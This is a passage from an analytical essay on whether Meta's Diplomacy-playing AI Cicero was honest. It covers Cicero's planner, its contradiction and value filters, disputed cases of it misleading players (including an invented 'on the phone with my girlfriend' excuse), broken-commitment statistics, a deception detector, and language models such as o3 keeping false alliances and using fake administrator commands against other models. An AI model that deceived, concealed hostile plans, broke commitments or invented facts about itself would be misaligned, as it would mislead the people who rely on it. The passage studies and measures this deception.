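where Q(a) is the expected score from a. piKL repeats this calculation for the players in turn and averages the results.

Suppose Italy has told Cicero that it will leave Austria alone. Based on the conversation, the anchor policy assigns a probability of 0.9 to Italy keeping its word and 0.02 to it attacking, but attacking would raise Italy's expected score by 0.02. With λ at 0.3, the odds that Italy keeps its promise rather than attacks fall only from 45 to 1 to about 42 to 1. With λ at 0.001, the attack becomes almost certain. To predict other players, Cicero drew λ at random from six values spread between 0.001 and 0.3, which the team then adjusted for how uncertain the position was, so its forecasts allowed for both loyal and opportunistic opponents.

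Conversations are private, so Cicero makes these predictions separately for each other player, using only the messages it has exchanged with that player. It then combines the predictions, allowing for deals the others may have made without its knowledge, and looks for its best orders.

### Intents

Cicero's planner gives the language model an "intent", which is a set of moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. For example, if the intent is for Cicero's army to enter Bulgaria with the other player's support, the language model writes a message asking for that support. "Intent" is a technical label and does not imply that Cicero has intentions in the way a person does.

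Meta's *Cicero AI negotiates persuades and cooperates with people* describes how Cicero produces a message. Cicero predicts what everyone will do, refines the prediction by planning, forms an intent for itself and its partner, and generates several candidate messages. Filters then reject some of them.

*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, who worked on both *Deal or No Deal?* and Cicero, as saying that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". He explained that its messages matched the moves it planned at the time, but that it sometimes changed its plans later.

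### Teaching the model what messages mean

To train a language model to write from intents, the team needed an intent for each of the millions of human messages. The orders that players went on to submit were unreliable labels, because some players had lied and others had changed their plans later in the turn. If a player promised support and then attacked, labeling the promise with the attack would have taught the model to write friendly promises when the intent was to attack.

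The team instead trained another model to predict players' orders from their conversations, and used its predictions as labels. They wanted this model to assume that players meant what they wrote, so they trained it on a "truthful" subset of the data. To select this subset, they used a language model to estimate how likely somebody was to begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores. When they labelled a message, they also hid everything that came after it and added two invented replies in which both players confirmed that they had entered the orders.

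On 194 messages that the researchers labelled by hand, the finished model's predictions contained the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler version. The truthful subset accounted for the last 4 points of that improvement.

This measure affected how the language model learned to connect words with moves, but it did not keep lies out of its training data. The team labelled every message and trained on nearly all of them, including false promises, each paired with the move it appeared to promise. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) states that the team explicitly excluded deceptive training data, but Brown and colleagues describe that exclusion only for the model that predicts orders. The detector also identified lies only indirectly, and would have given a low score to a lie that rarely provokes a complaint. The team measured how much the detector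 improved the labels, not how many lies it caught.

### Writing from the planned move

During a game, the planner supplies the intents, giving the language model the one set of orders it currently plans for Cicero to play. Bakhtin and colleagues say that this choice "maximizes Cicero's honesty". The planner could instead have supplied whatever false plan would be most useful for the other player to believe.

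For the other half of the intent, the partner's moves, the planner lists moves that the partner is reasonably likely to make and that people would plausibly discuss in that situation. It then picks the one that is best for Cicero. So the part of a message about Cicero's own moves truthfully reflects what it plans to do, while the part about the partner's moves is a request.

The team asked two expert players to judge messages in 126 situations. Before any filtering, 76% of the model's messages were consistent with the plan when it had no information about the board or an intent. Adding the board raised this to 83%, and then adding the intent raised it to 93%. The experts were co-authors and had picked the situations for being interesting, but they did not know which version had written each message.

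An intent also covers only two players' moves, not what a third player will do, why Cicero attacked last year, or anything outside the game. The team considered richer intents that included other players' moves or a tone of voice, but these were harder to label and plan. They found that the language model invented details about a personal life and earlier games, because people on the website chatted about such things. They blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game", but this could stop only the inventions that used them.

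The honesty measures did not cover telling players that they were talking to a program. Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league, and the researchers told them only after the experiment that one of their opponents had been a program. They feared that players would try to identify it and treat it differently. In an earlier experiment without conversation, some people had tried to find the program they were playing against so they could attack it.

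Basing messages on planned moves becomes awkward when Cicero plans to attack the recipient. People seldom announce an attack to the victim, so the language model had few examples to learn from. A truthful announcement would also help the victim defend. In one of Bakhtin and colleagues' illustrations, England plans to occupy Norway and make an aggressive move against Russia in the Barents Sea. England tells Germany about both moves but only asks Russia whether it would mind an English army in Norway. Nothing in the message to Russia contradicts the plan, but Russia could easily conclude that England planned only to occupy Norway. Mary's answer about Valentino misled in the same way.

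### Rejecting messages that contradict the plan

Because the language model did not always follow its intent, the team added a filter for contradictions. Before sending a message, Cicero uses a model of human play to estimate the probability of its planned orders with and without the message in the conversation. The filter rejects the message if adding it makes those orders noticeably less likely. For example, "I'm staying out of Burgundy" would lower the estimated probability of a planned move to Burgundy.

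Brown and colleagues set the filter's threshold using 1,013 messages from an early version of Cicero, 20 of which experts had marked as contradicting their intents. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) and also rejected 24% of the other messages. By those figures, it would have let through about 760 messages, 7 of which contradicted their intents, reducing the share of such messages from 2% to a little under 1%.

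If the final version of Cicero made mistakes at the same rate, about 50 of the 5,277 messages it sent in the league would have contradicted its plan at the moment of sending. This estimate is rough because the team chose the filter's threshold on the same messages they used to measure its performance. Those messages also included just 20 contradictions, so the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 43% to 82%. Jonathan Gray, one of the developers, said in a December 2022 Reddit Q&A, where the team posted as MetaAI_Official, that the filter removes "the most egregious cases".

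The filter could also miss contradictions where they matter most, in messages sent before an unexpected attack. Its threshold was a fall of 0.005, apparently in the probability of the planned orders. Suppose Cicero plans an attack that a person would choose with probability 0.02. If a reassuring message lowers that to 0.01, the filter rejects the message. But if the probability starts at 0.004, as it might for an unexpected attack, it cannot fall by 0.005, and the filter would let any reassurance through. These probabilities are for a complete set of orders to all of a player's units, so low values need not be rare.

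### Plans that last until the next message

Both the intents and the contradiction filter tie a message to Cicero's plan at the time it writes the message. But Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest version at the end of the turn. For example, Cicero, playing Austria, might tell Italy that it will stay out of Tyrolia. If Germany then offers to support an Austrian attack there, the planner may switch to attacking. Italy would then lose Tyrolia even though Cicero's message was accurate when it was sent.

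A person who had sincerely changed their mind might write to Italy again to say so. *We need to talk about Cicero* treats this as a large part of the difference between changing one's mind and deceiving someone. It gives the example of a prospective flatmate who takes a job in another city. Telling the other person at once, rather than staying silent for weeks, lets them make new arrangements. Cicero has no step for telling a player that its plan has changed. A separate model predicts whether to send a message and to whom, using the conversation and the position on the board, but it does not take the plan as an input. The team added a rule that prompts a message when the plan at the start of a turn involves cooperation, but no equivalent rule for later changes of plan.

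Players in the league games had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and Cicero needed 10 to 30 seconds to write a message. The team therefore ran each of Cicero's six conversations on a separate machine, and only a message from the player in that conversation could interrupt the writing. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero's messages could be slightly out of date as a result. For example, Cicero could send England an inaccurate message about a plan that a message from Germany had already changed.

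*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the writer Gwern, who argues that honesty, like security, is a property of a whole system and not of its parts, so honest components can add up to deceptive behaviour. He speculated that training might have introduced deception unnoticed into Cicero's value estimates. *We need to talk about Cicero* goes further, arguing that Cicero "gamed" a loose rule against backstabbing. That term suggests that Cicero learned to get around the rule during training, which does not fit the design well, because the self-play games that trained the value function contained no messages. Cicero could not have learned from those games to exploit what it said. A simpler explanation is that the developers never required Cicero to keep the same plan.

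### Promises about later turns

Diplomacy players often bargain over future turns, for example by offering help now in return for help next year. Cicero's intents therefore extend beyond the current turn, up to the next turn in which units can move. The planner works out only the current turn. A different model, trained to predict which moves people's messages would be about, fills in the rest. The team did this to save time and because future positions are so uncertain.

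Suppose that in spring Cicero offers to help Turkey into Greece in the autumn. The offer reflects what a human player might propose at that point, but the planner has not compared it with the alternatives. In autumn, the planner starts again from the new position, and the promise affects its decision only as part of the conversation. According to the developer Emily Dinan, the models can process only a few turns of conversation, so older promises have no effect.

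The contradiction filter does not help here, because it checks only Cicero's orders for the current turn. Such a promise is hard to call sincere or insincere, as were the agreements made by Kramár and colleagues' Conditional Deviator, which agreed to contracts before it had chosen a move.

### Filtering out costly honesty

The team wanted to stop Cicero from revealing its attacks, so they added another filter that rejects messages likely to lower its score. Cicero generates eight candidate messages. For each one, it predicts how the recipient would play after reading it, then estimates its own expected score if it carries out its plan. When the best and worst candidates differ by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, Cicero discards the worst three and picks at random from the rest. The team set these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time.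 Experts compared messages the filter had kept with ones it had discarded, and when they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time.

Brown and colleagues justify this by comparing Diplomacy with rock-paper-scissors, where no sensible player announces their move in advance. Noam Brown, another developer, said on Reddit that Cicero might "strategically withhold details" from a player it was going to attack. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* describes the same mechanism as a filter that conceals hostile plans.

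When Cicero plans an attack, the contradiction filter tends to reject messages that deny the attack, while the value filter tends to reject messages that reveal it. Messages about something else pass both filters, so Cicero may talk to its target about another front, which leaves the target less likely to expect the attack. The value filter selects messages by how their effect on the reader's moves changes Cicero's expected score, even though reinforcement learning did not teach Cicero to write misleading messages.

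### How much a promise weighs

Whatever Cicero has said, its final orders depend on one rule. It chooses the set of orders a with the highest value of

u(a) + λ · log τ(a),

where u(a) is its expected final score if it plays a, and τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose a, given the position and the conversation. The team set λ to 0.003 and used natural logarithms. The planner compares up to 35 sets of orders, and the conversation affects its choice among them mainly through τ.

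Suppose Cicero has promised to support France, so that, given the conversation, the promised orders have a probability of 0.9 and attacking France has a probability of 0.02. The second term is then 0.003 × log 0.9 = −0.0003 for keeping the promise and 0.003 × log 0.02 = −0.0117 for attacking. The difference is 0.0114, so Cicero attacks if it estimates that attacking will raise its final score by more than about 0.011.

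That is about 8% of an average player's score of 0.143. In the earlier example, the leader finished with 10 centres and a score of 0.42. Taking one more centre from the second-placed player would have raised this to 0.50, a gain of about 0.076. On the last turn of that game, an attack would be worth breaking the promise for if it raised the chance of capturing that centre by 15 percentage points and had no other effect.

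The threshold rises slowly as the attack becomes less like what a person would do:

| Probability of the attack, given the conversation | Extra expected score needed to break a promise with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 |
| 0.02 | 0.011 |
| 0.001 | 0.020 |
| 0.0001 | 0.027 |

A gain of less than 0.03 is enough for Cicero to choose even an attack that a person would make only once in 10,000 such situations. The team noted that such a small λ makes Cicero prefer moves consistent with the conversation when several moves have similar values, so a promise works as a tie-breaker.

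The anchor policy also predicts what people do, and people break promises. Brown and colleagues do not describe training this model only on the truthful subset. If human players often attack after making a certain kind of promise, τ gives the attack a higher probability, and Cicero's penalty for attacking is smaller. Cicero has no separate term for having made a promise.

A planner could also keep promises because breaking them would hurt it later, as when Kramár and colleagues' Sanctioning Agents punished deviators. Cicero's planner has no direct way to account for this harm. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect its relationships with other players over the course of the game. Its value function takes in the position and recent orders but not the conversation, so it gives the same score to two positions that differ only in whether France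 feels betrayed.

According to *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, Adam Lerer, another of the developers, said the team abandoned deception partly because Cicero was not very good at working out how much a particular lie would damage later cooperation. This was a sensible reason not to let it lie on purpose, but it applies equally to changing plans after making a promise, which the design allowed.

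Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on the project, said that Cicero did clearly better when it was honest. In the team's simulated games against six programs that imitated people, Cicero scored an average of 32.0%, and a version without intents or filters scored 35.5%. But Brown and colleagues warn that the imitators responded mainly to the number of messages they received, so these games provide little evidence of how people would react to honesty.

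A larger λ would have held Cicero more firmly to its promises, but it would also have made Cicero easier to manipulate. In one test, the model that imitates people gave England a 94% chance of sending its army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, and the model switched to an 85% chance of Belgium. People usually send such thanks only after a real agreement, so the model treated the thanks as evidence of one. The planner corrects this error by checking whether the move is good, but a much larger λ would have made it harder for Cicero to ignore promises that other players had invented for it.

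## What Cicero did in play, and whether it lied

Meta entered Cicero in an online Diplomacy league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Bakhtin and colleagues report that it played 40 games and averaged a score of 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. An average player scores about 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants that was part of the league.

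No message during the games suggested that anybody thought they were playing a program, though one player mentioned a suspicion in the chat after a game. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that Cicero avoided detection partly because the negotiation periods were short and people make similar mistakes. They called Cicero "largely honest" but acknowledged that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. They did not report how often it kept its promises.

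### The examples in the transcripts

For *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues went through records of these games and concluded that Cicero had planned deceptions in advance, broken deals and told outright lies. In their view, an honest commitment has to be sincere when somebody makes it, and the person then has to keep it. They gave four main examples:

- Cicero, playing France, discussed with Germany an invasion of the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.
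- In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, an area that both sides promise to stay out of. It soon proposed to Germany that they attack England instead.
- Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia after making a non-aggression agreement. When Russia's player asked why, Cicero answered, "I thought you would take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and stab me."
- Cicero's computers went down for ten minutes during a game. When it came back, a player asked where it had been, and it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

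In the game that included the North Sea exchange, Cicero finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Park and colleagues say its repeated deception helped it win. They also say it systematically betrayed its allies, but they chose their examples from more than 5,000 messages and did not count how many promises Cicero made or broke.

Mike Lewis, one of the developers, had given their main answer before this criticism appeared. He said that Cicero would never intentionally backstab but sometimes changed its plans. On Reddit, his colleagues had made more limited claims about its honesty. Emily Dinan, another developer, was Park and colleagues' source for the girlfriend message.

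### Did Cicero change its mind?

Lewis's answer is plausible in general, because Cicero recalculated its plan with every message. Whether his answer explains a particular message depends on what Cicero planned when it wrote that message.

The North Sea exchange is the hardest to explain as a change of plan. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero cannot have changed its mind, because it promised to defend England only after planning the attack with Germany. The order of the messages does not quite prove this. Cicero opened by asking Germany which of them should move into the North Sea, but that question committed neither country to an attack. The plan may also have changed twice, from attacking England to supporting it and back again. Talking to England would have made support more likely, because Cicero's planner slightly favoured orders that a person would be likely to choose after such a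 conversation. But this effect was weak, and would have changed the plan only if the two options had similar expected scores.

Another explanation is that Cicero's plan stayed the same and its message to England contradicted it. Judging by the developers' test of the contradiction filter, several dozen such messages would have got through during the league, and Park and colleagues were looking for the worst ones. The value filter could have made this more likely, because if Cicero planned to attack, it would have tended to keep a message that led England to leave the North Sea undefended.

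The wording of the promise suggests a way to test these explanations. Diplomacy has no conditional orders, so Cicero could keep a promise to defend England "if anyone invaded" only by ordering the support before it knew whether an attack was coming. If Cicero's planned orders included that support when it wrote to England, the promise was sincere. If they did not, the message was false when Cicero sent it, unless it referred to a later turn, for which the planner had not yet worked out orders. A log of the planner's output would show which was the case, but the messages and moves that Park and colleagues argue from cannot.

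On any of these accounts, Cicero misled England. Its last message to Germany mentioned that England believed France supported it, and Cicero did nothing to correct that belief. Chisholm and Feehan's broad definition would count this as deception. Park and colleagues' phrase "premeditated deception" also implies that Cicero decided in advance what England should believe. But Cicero's planner chose military orders, and no part of the system planned what England would believe.

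The demilitarised zone is easier to reconcile with a change of plan, because an agreement to stay out of a region is consistent with any orders that leave the region alone. Cicero had recalculated its orders by the time it made its proposal to Germany in a separate conversation. The proposed attack might also have avoided the zone or been meant for a later turn, so both messages could have matched Cicero's plan. England would still have had reason to take the agreement as a sign of peace. Cicero's intents listed only moves, so they could not include such a general understanding.

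Cicero's promise to Russia fits Lewis's explanation best. Cicero had made the non-aggression agreement earlier in the game, and old promises had little or no effect on its planner. So the promise could have been accurate when Cicero made it and still have had almost no influence by the time Cicero attacked.

Cicero's explanation to Russia is more doubtful than its promise. The planner predicted other players' moves, so its logs might include a predicted Russian attack. But the language model received only the intended moves, the position and the conversation, not the reasons for the moves. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this limited Cicero's ability to explain its actions. The supplement to their paper describes the language model as poor at giving reasons, and says they trained a filter to recognise bad ones. They made examples for the filter by having a weaker model complete openings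 such as "I moved to the English Channel because". Cicero's answer to Russia was probably what a human player would have said in that situation. It might have matched the planner's prediction, but the language model could not check.

A change of plan cannot explain the girlfriend message, which was not about moves. The team's list of blocked phrases was meant to stop invented personal details like this one, but evidently missed it. Park and colleagues suggest that the message may have made the other player trust Cicero more, by making it seem like a human with a girlfriend. That is possible, but they give no evidence that Cicero selected the message for this effect. It is the clearest falsehood of the four, since nothing that happened later could have made it true. It was a lie in the traditional sense only if Cicero believed it was false, and Cicero's design included no record of facts about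 itself.

### Games against people who knew about the program

In 2024 Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 new games to compare Cicero's honesty with that of human players. Each game had two to four people, with copies of Cicero in the other seats. The researchers found the players through Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and told them they would face a program. A game usually lasted 14 turns of movement, with ten minutes to negotiate each turn. Players marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie. They also entered their planned moves before each round of negotiation.

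Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than people playing the same power, for all seven powers. The difference was largest for Austria (7.9 centres for Cicero and 1.0 for people) and smallest for Italy (4.1 and 3.9).

Cicero could not pass as a person in these games. The researchers scored players' guesses about who was a program on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed programs and false accusations. The average score rose from 0.58 after the first turn of movement to 0.81 by the end.

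The researchers used their program for interpreting messages to detect broken commitments, with the following results:

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero to another copy of Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Person to another person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

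By this measure, Cicero broke commitments to people about half as often per message as people did to each other. To test the detector, experts labelled 4,792 messages and found 28 broken commitments. The detector caught 20 of them, a recall of 0.71. It also wrongly flagged 19 messages, so about half of its warnings were correct, a precision of 0.51. In one mistake, Italy agreed to make a move if a condition was met, and the program that interprets messages left out the condition.

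Those 19 mistakes are about 0.4% of the messages with no broken commitment. If the detector made mistakes at the same rate for everyone, they would account for about half of Cicero's 0.76% but only about a quarter of the 1.5% between people, and the true difference would be larger than the table shows. It could be smaller if the detector misread people's messages more often than Cicero's.

### Why a rate per message understates broken promises

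A per-message rate such as 0.76% makes broken promises sound rarer than they are, because most messages contain no promise. When Wongkamjan and colleagues annotated 8,878 messages and parts of messages from earlier games, about half expressed no intention to do anything on the board. If a player sends 200 messages, 20 of which promise a particular move, and breaks one of those promises, the rate is 0.5% per message but 5% per promise. Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report how many of Cicero's messages contained promises, so nobody can calculate its rate per promise from their figures.

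Each copy of Cicero also sent more messages than each person did, about 205 per game compared with about 107. By the detector's count, each copy broke about 1.3 commitments per game and each person about 1.4, so Cicero's advantage per message almost disappears when measured per player.

The count leaves out some kinds of promise altogether, and these are the kinds that Cicero's design did least to protect. The detector compares a message with the orders its sender submits, so it cannot recognise a betrayed alliance if nobody promised a particular move. In one game, it missed a deception by a person playing Italy, who welcomed an offer from Cicero, playing Turkey, to work together but did not name a move. The detector also looks back only one message, so it misses agreements that players reach over a long discussion. It would probably have missed Cicero's non-aggression agreement with Russia,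 and it may well have missed the demilitarised zone.

Every broken commitment also counts the same, whether it did an ally no harm or lost them the game. Kramár and colleagues' Learned Deviator, for example, broke very few contracts, but it broke them when it had a lot to gain.

### Lies, broken promises and suspicion

People also break promises that they made sincerely. In a sample of 1,611 messages that people sent, the experts judged 16 deceptive because the sender had not followed through. The senders had marked only 3 of these as lies. In one case, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. France agreed, marked its answer as true, and then moved to Burgundy. Senders also marked 72 messages as lies that the experts did not count, often because the messages were about relationships rather than particular moves. The marked lies and the broken commitments were therefore mostly different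 messages.

Players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions were unreliable. Of the 162 messages from other people that players marked as lies, the senders had marked only 5 as lies themselves. In a sample of 1,868 messages from people and Cicero, players suspected 289, and the experts agreed that only 5 of those were lies.

The doubled rate of suspicion therefore reflects how Cicero came across more than how often it lied. In a survey, 45% of responses agreed that human players communicated transparently, and 17% agreed that the AI players did. People also lied more to Cicero than to one another. They marked as lies 273 of the messages they sent to Cicero (about 5%) and 45 of those they sent to one another (about 2%). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied more freely to Cicero because they believed it would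 not hold a grudge. That belief would have been largely correct, because Cicero's value function did not take the conversation into account.

### How little talking helped Cicero win

If Cicero won by deceiving people, its messages should have made a large difference to its results. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested how much talking helped in 180 games between seven copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The messages were of three kinds, with 60 games for each:

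- ordinary English messages
- only messages about moves and other actions in the game
- random messages from old games between people

The researchers then estimated how many extra supply centres each kind of message added, after adjusting for which power a copy was playing. The most useful kind, messages about actions in the game, added an average of 0.2 more centres than random messages, which was not a statistically significant difference (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

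This is good evidence that Cicero plays strongly without saying anything useful, but the games had no human players. People respond to flattery and reassurance in ways that copies of Cicero may not. The researchers planned games between people and a version of Cicero that could send only messages about moves, which would be a better test.

Their other games do suggest that Cicero had only modest influence over people. An attempt at persuasion counted as successful when the recipient had not planned a move, received a suggestion to make it, and then made it. Both people and Cicero tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of their attempts, while Cicero persuaded people in 10.9% of its attempts. People persuaded Cicero in only 8.6% of their attempts.

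This makes it less likely that the North Sea deception decided the game, since a program that wins most games through its tactics would probably have done well anyway. The deception may still have helped, because a single undefended region can matter a great deal at the right moment.

### Detecting offers that are too good to be true

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, tried to recognise deceptive offers before the recipient acts on them. Their method, CTRL-D, uses Cicero's value function, which estimates each player's final score. Suppose that Austria asks Italy to make a certain move and promises a move of its own in return. CTRL-D calculates three quantities:

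- **Bait** is how much Italy would gain by making the move if Austria kept its promise.
- **Switch** is how much worse off Italy would be, having made the move, if Austria broke its promise.
- **Edge** is how much Austria would gain from Italy making the move if Austria was going to break its promise.

For example, suppose Italy's expected score is 0.14 if it follows its own plan while Austria does what it promised. Accepting Austria's offer would raise this to 0.18 if Austria kept its word, but lower it to 0.09 if Austria did not. The bait is the gain of 0.04 over Italy's own plan, and the switch is the 0.09 difference between Austria keeping its word and breaking it. If betraying Italy would earn Austria 0.20 with Italy's help and 0.15 without it, the edge is 0.05. A small neural network takes these three numbers and a numerical representation of the message, and classifies the offer as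 deceptive or not.

The researchers tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages from games between people, who had marked 80 of the messages as lies. It flagged 20 messages and was right about 19, for a precision of 0.950 and a recall of 0.238. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no specific proposal about moves that it could evaluate. For comparison, the language model Llama 3.1 judged each message from its text, the position and Cicero's prediction of the sender's moves. It flagged 45.5% of the messages, and fewer than one in ten of those were lies.

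They then ran CTRL-D on a much larger set of games from Meta, where it flagged 1.4% of the messages it examined. Reviewers compared the flagged promises with the senders' final orders and confirmed 72.7% as broken. This is not directly comparable with the 95.0%, because players in the first set had marked their own lies. The researchers do not report a separate result for Cicero's messages, so the test does not show how often Cicero deceived people.

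CTRL-D raised one false alarm in the first test. Germany had promised not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre and kept its word, though it could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia. Bait, switch and edge measure how tempting a betrayal is, and a person may resist the temptation. Cicero chose its orders with the same kind of value estimates, and a small expected gain was enough for it to break a promise, so it usually carried out a tempting betrayal.

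### Honest messages and kept promises

Lewis's claim and Park and colleagues' criticism are largely compatible. Lewis was talking about whether Cicero's messages matched its plan when it sent them. The design and the developers' tests suggest that they usually did, although the girlfriend message had no plan to match and the promise to England may have contradicted one. Park and colleagues' standard also required Cicero to keep its commitments, and the developers never built anything to ensure that. "Largely honest" fairly describes most of Cicero's messages taken one at a time, but it is little help in judging whether an ally could rely on Cicero until the end of the turn.

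A promise is useful because the speaker is supposed to keep it even when a better option appears. A forecast such as "I plan to support you" can be honest even if the plan changes a minute later, but "I promise to support you" gives the listener a reason to stop worrying about such changes. Cicero's messages used the language of promises, but Cicero was designed to treat them as forecasts. The people reading them had no way to tell, and they planned their moves as if the promises would hold.

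Cicero's language model had learned from millions of messages in which people made promises and complained about betrayal, and it could use the word "stab" correctly in reply to a player Cicero had attacked. It may have represented something about broken promises, though none of these studies looked inside it to find out. But the planner chose the moves, and it received the conversation mainly as probabilities of what people would do next. Whatever the language model had learned about why betrayal matters to people did not give the planner a reason to avoid betraying them.

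Meta could have made Cicero more reliable by subtracting a fixed amount from the expected score of any orders that broke one of its own promises. With a penalty of 0.05, the gain needed to break a typical promise would have risen from about 0.011 to about 0.061. Unlike making Cicero imitate human play more closely, this penalty would apply only to promises in its own messages. Cicero would keep more promises because breaking them would lower its expected score, much as a racing program avoids collisions that lose it points. Cicero would also need a program to recognise promises in ordinary English. If that program were no better than the 2024 detector, about half of the broken promises it reported would be mistakes, and Cicero would sometimes give up a good move to keep a promise it had never made.

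## How language models behave in the same games

Cicero's planner made little use of whatever its language model had learned about promises. When a general-purpose language model plays Diplomacy, the same network writes the messages and chooses the orders, so what it has learned about honesty and betrayal could affect both.

In an early comparison, the MACHIAVELLI benchmark of 2023, Pan and colleagues placed language models and agents trained by reward in the same text games and examined the trade-off between scoring points and behaving ethically. By 2026 language models could run a simulated business for a year, and much of the newer evidence comes from games and simulations in which the models compete with one another.

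A model may lie in these settings for different reasons. Lying may be part of the game, as bluffing is in poker. The prompt may encourage it by telling the model to win at any cost, in which case a milder prompt should make lies rarer. Or the model may be ready to deceive in general, including people who have not agreed to play. Researchers can detect this general readiness only by testing the model on tasks outside the game.

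### Eighteen models play Diplomacy

In June 2025 the media company Every released *AI Diplomacy*, a version of the board game Diplomacy in which language models play all seven powers. Seven models play at a time, from a list of 18 by developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In each negotiation phase a model can send up to five messages, privately or to all players, before everyone submits orders. Alex Duffy, who built the project, wanted to know which models were trustworthy and which would win under pressure.

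OpenAI's o3 was the most skilled deceiver. Every's *Would your LLM ever lie to you* describes a game in which o3 led a coalition against Germany when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro looked likely to win. It secretly protected Germany from elimination, then took the victory itself at the last moment. Xataka On's *A programmer had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other AI models play* reports that o3 kept up false alliances for more than 40 turns and created "parallel realities" for different players. A player that keeps incompatible stories straight for that long is probably tracking what each rival believes, whereas no part of Cicero planned what another player would believe. If these accounts are accurate, o3 comes closer to deception in the traditional sense than Cicero did.

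Every reports that Anthropic's Claude models kept cooperating in *AI Diplomacy* even when they needed deception to survive. The project's makers wrote on Product Hunt that Claude 4 Opus "refused to betray anyone—even when losing", and Xataka On reports that it refused even when this guaranteed defeat.

These accounts do not show how much refusing to lie contributed to the losses. They describe memorable games, and a player who lost honestly might also have lost after lying. A better test would give the same model the same positions twice, once with an instruction to keep every promise and once without, and compare the results.

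### Measuring play and persuasion

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) also reports controlled experiments in which each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral. Players negotiated for three rounds before each set of moves, and games ended in the game year 1925 at the latest.

A model's score was the year it survived to, apparently counted from 1900, plus its final number of supply centres. A winner was credited with surviving to 1925 and received an extra point for each year left before then. A model that reached 1925 with 12 centres would score 25 + 12 = 37, while one that won in 1920 with 18 would score 25 + 18 + 5 = 48. Among 12 models, o3 had the highest average score, 41.2, followed by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 at 40.6. Google's small Gemma-3-12b had the lowest, 29.4.

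The scoring doesn't reward honesty, but one comparison suggests that friendly relations can hurt a model's score. With conversation, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.79). Without conversation, it won by 3.1 points (p = 0.021). o3 had stayed on good terms with the other players even as it expanded, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that this made it reluctant to take territory from allies. Kimi-K2 was also an aggressive negotiator, so it may have benefited more than o3 from conversation. Either way, o3 looks much less treacherous in these games than in Every's account. A model's behavior in Diplomacy may depend heavily on its opponents.

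Duffy and colleagues also tested what happens when a model is told to lie. They repeatedly replayed a single turn in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve relations using a particular method. Lies and apologies worked markedly more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and fake administrator commands, which the sender claimed the recipient had to obey, succeeded 31% of the time.

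This experiment does not show whether a model would choose to lie, because the prompt assigned the method. It does show that one model's lies can deceive another. Mistral-Small played all the targets, and a stronger model might be harder to fool.

### How often models broke their promises

For four of the models, Duffy and colleagues compared promises with orders in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, identified promises in the messages, and another judged from France's next orders whether it had kept them. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2.

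These rates are shares of promises, so they aren't comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, which was a share of all messages. They also varied greatly with the kind of promise:

| Kind of promise | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality (staying out of a conflict) | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Defence (such as a non-aggression pact) | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
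| Offence (such as a joint attack) | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| Support (helping another power's unit) | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that the models understood how much keeping a promise would hurt them strategically, since they mostly kept the promises that were easy to keep. A simpler explanation is that a player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas a promise of support requires a correct and fairly complicated order. The models had trouble with such orders: the game rejected between 6% and 14% of all the orders they gave, and the weaker models seldom used support at all. A model that meant to keep all its promises could still produce much the same ranking.

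The first judge's instructions to count phrases such as "Let's" and "We should" as implicit agreements may also have inflated the figures for joint attacks. If France wrote "Let's attack Germany" and then didn't attack because England declined, the judge could have recorded a broken promise.

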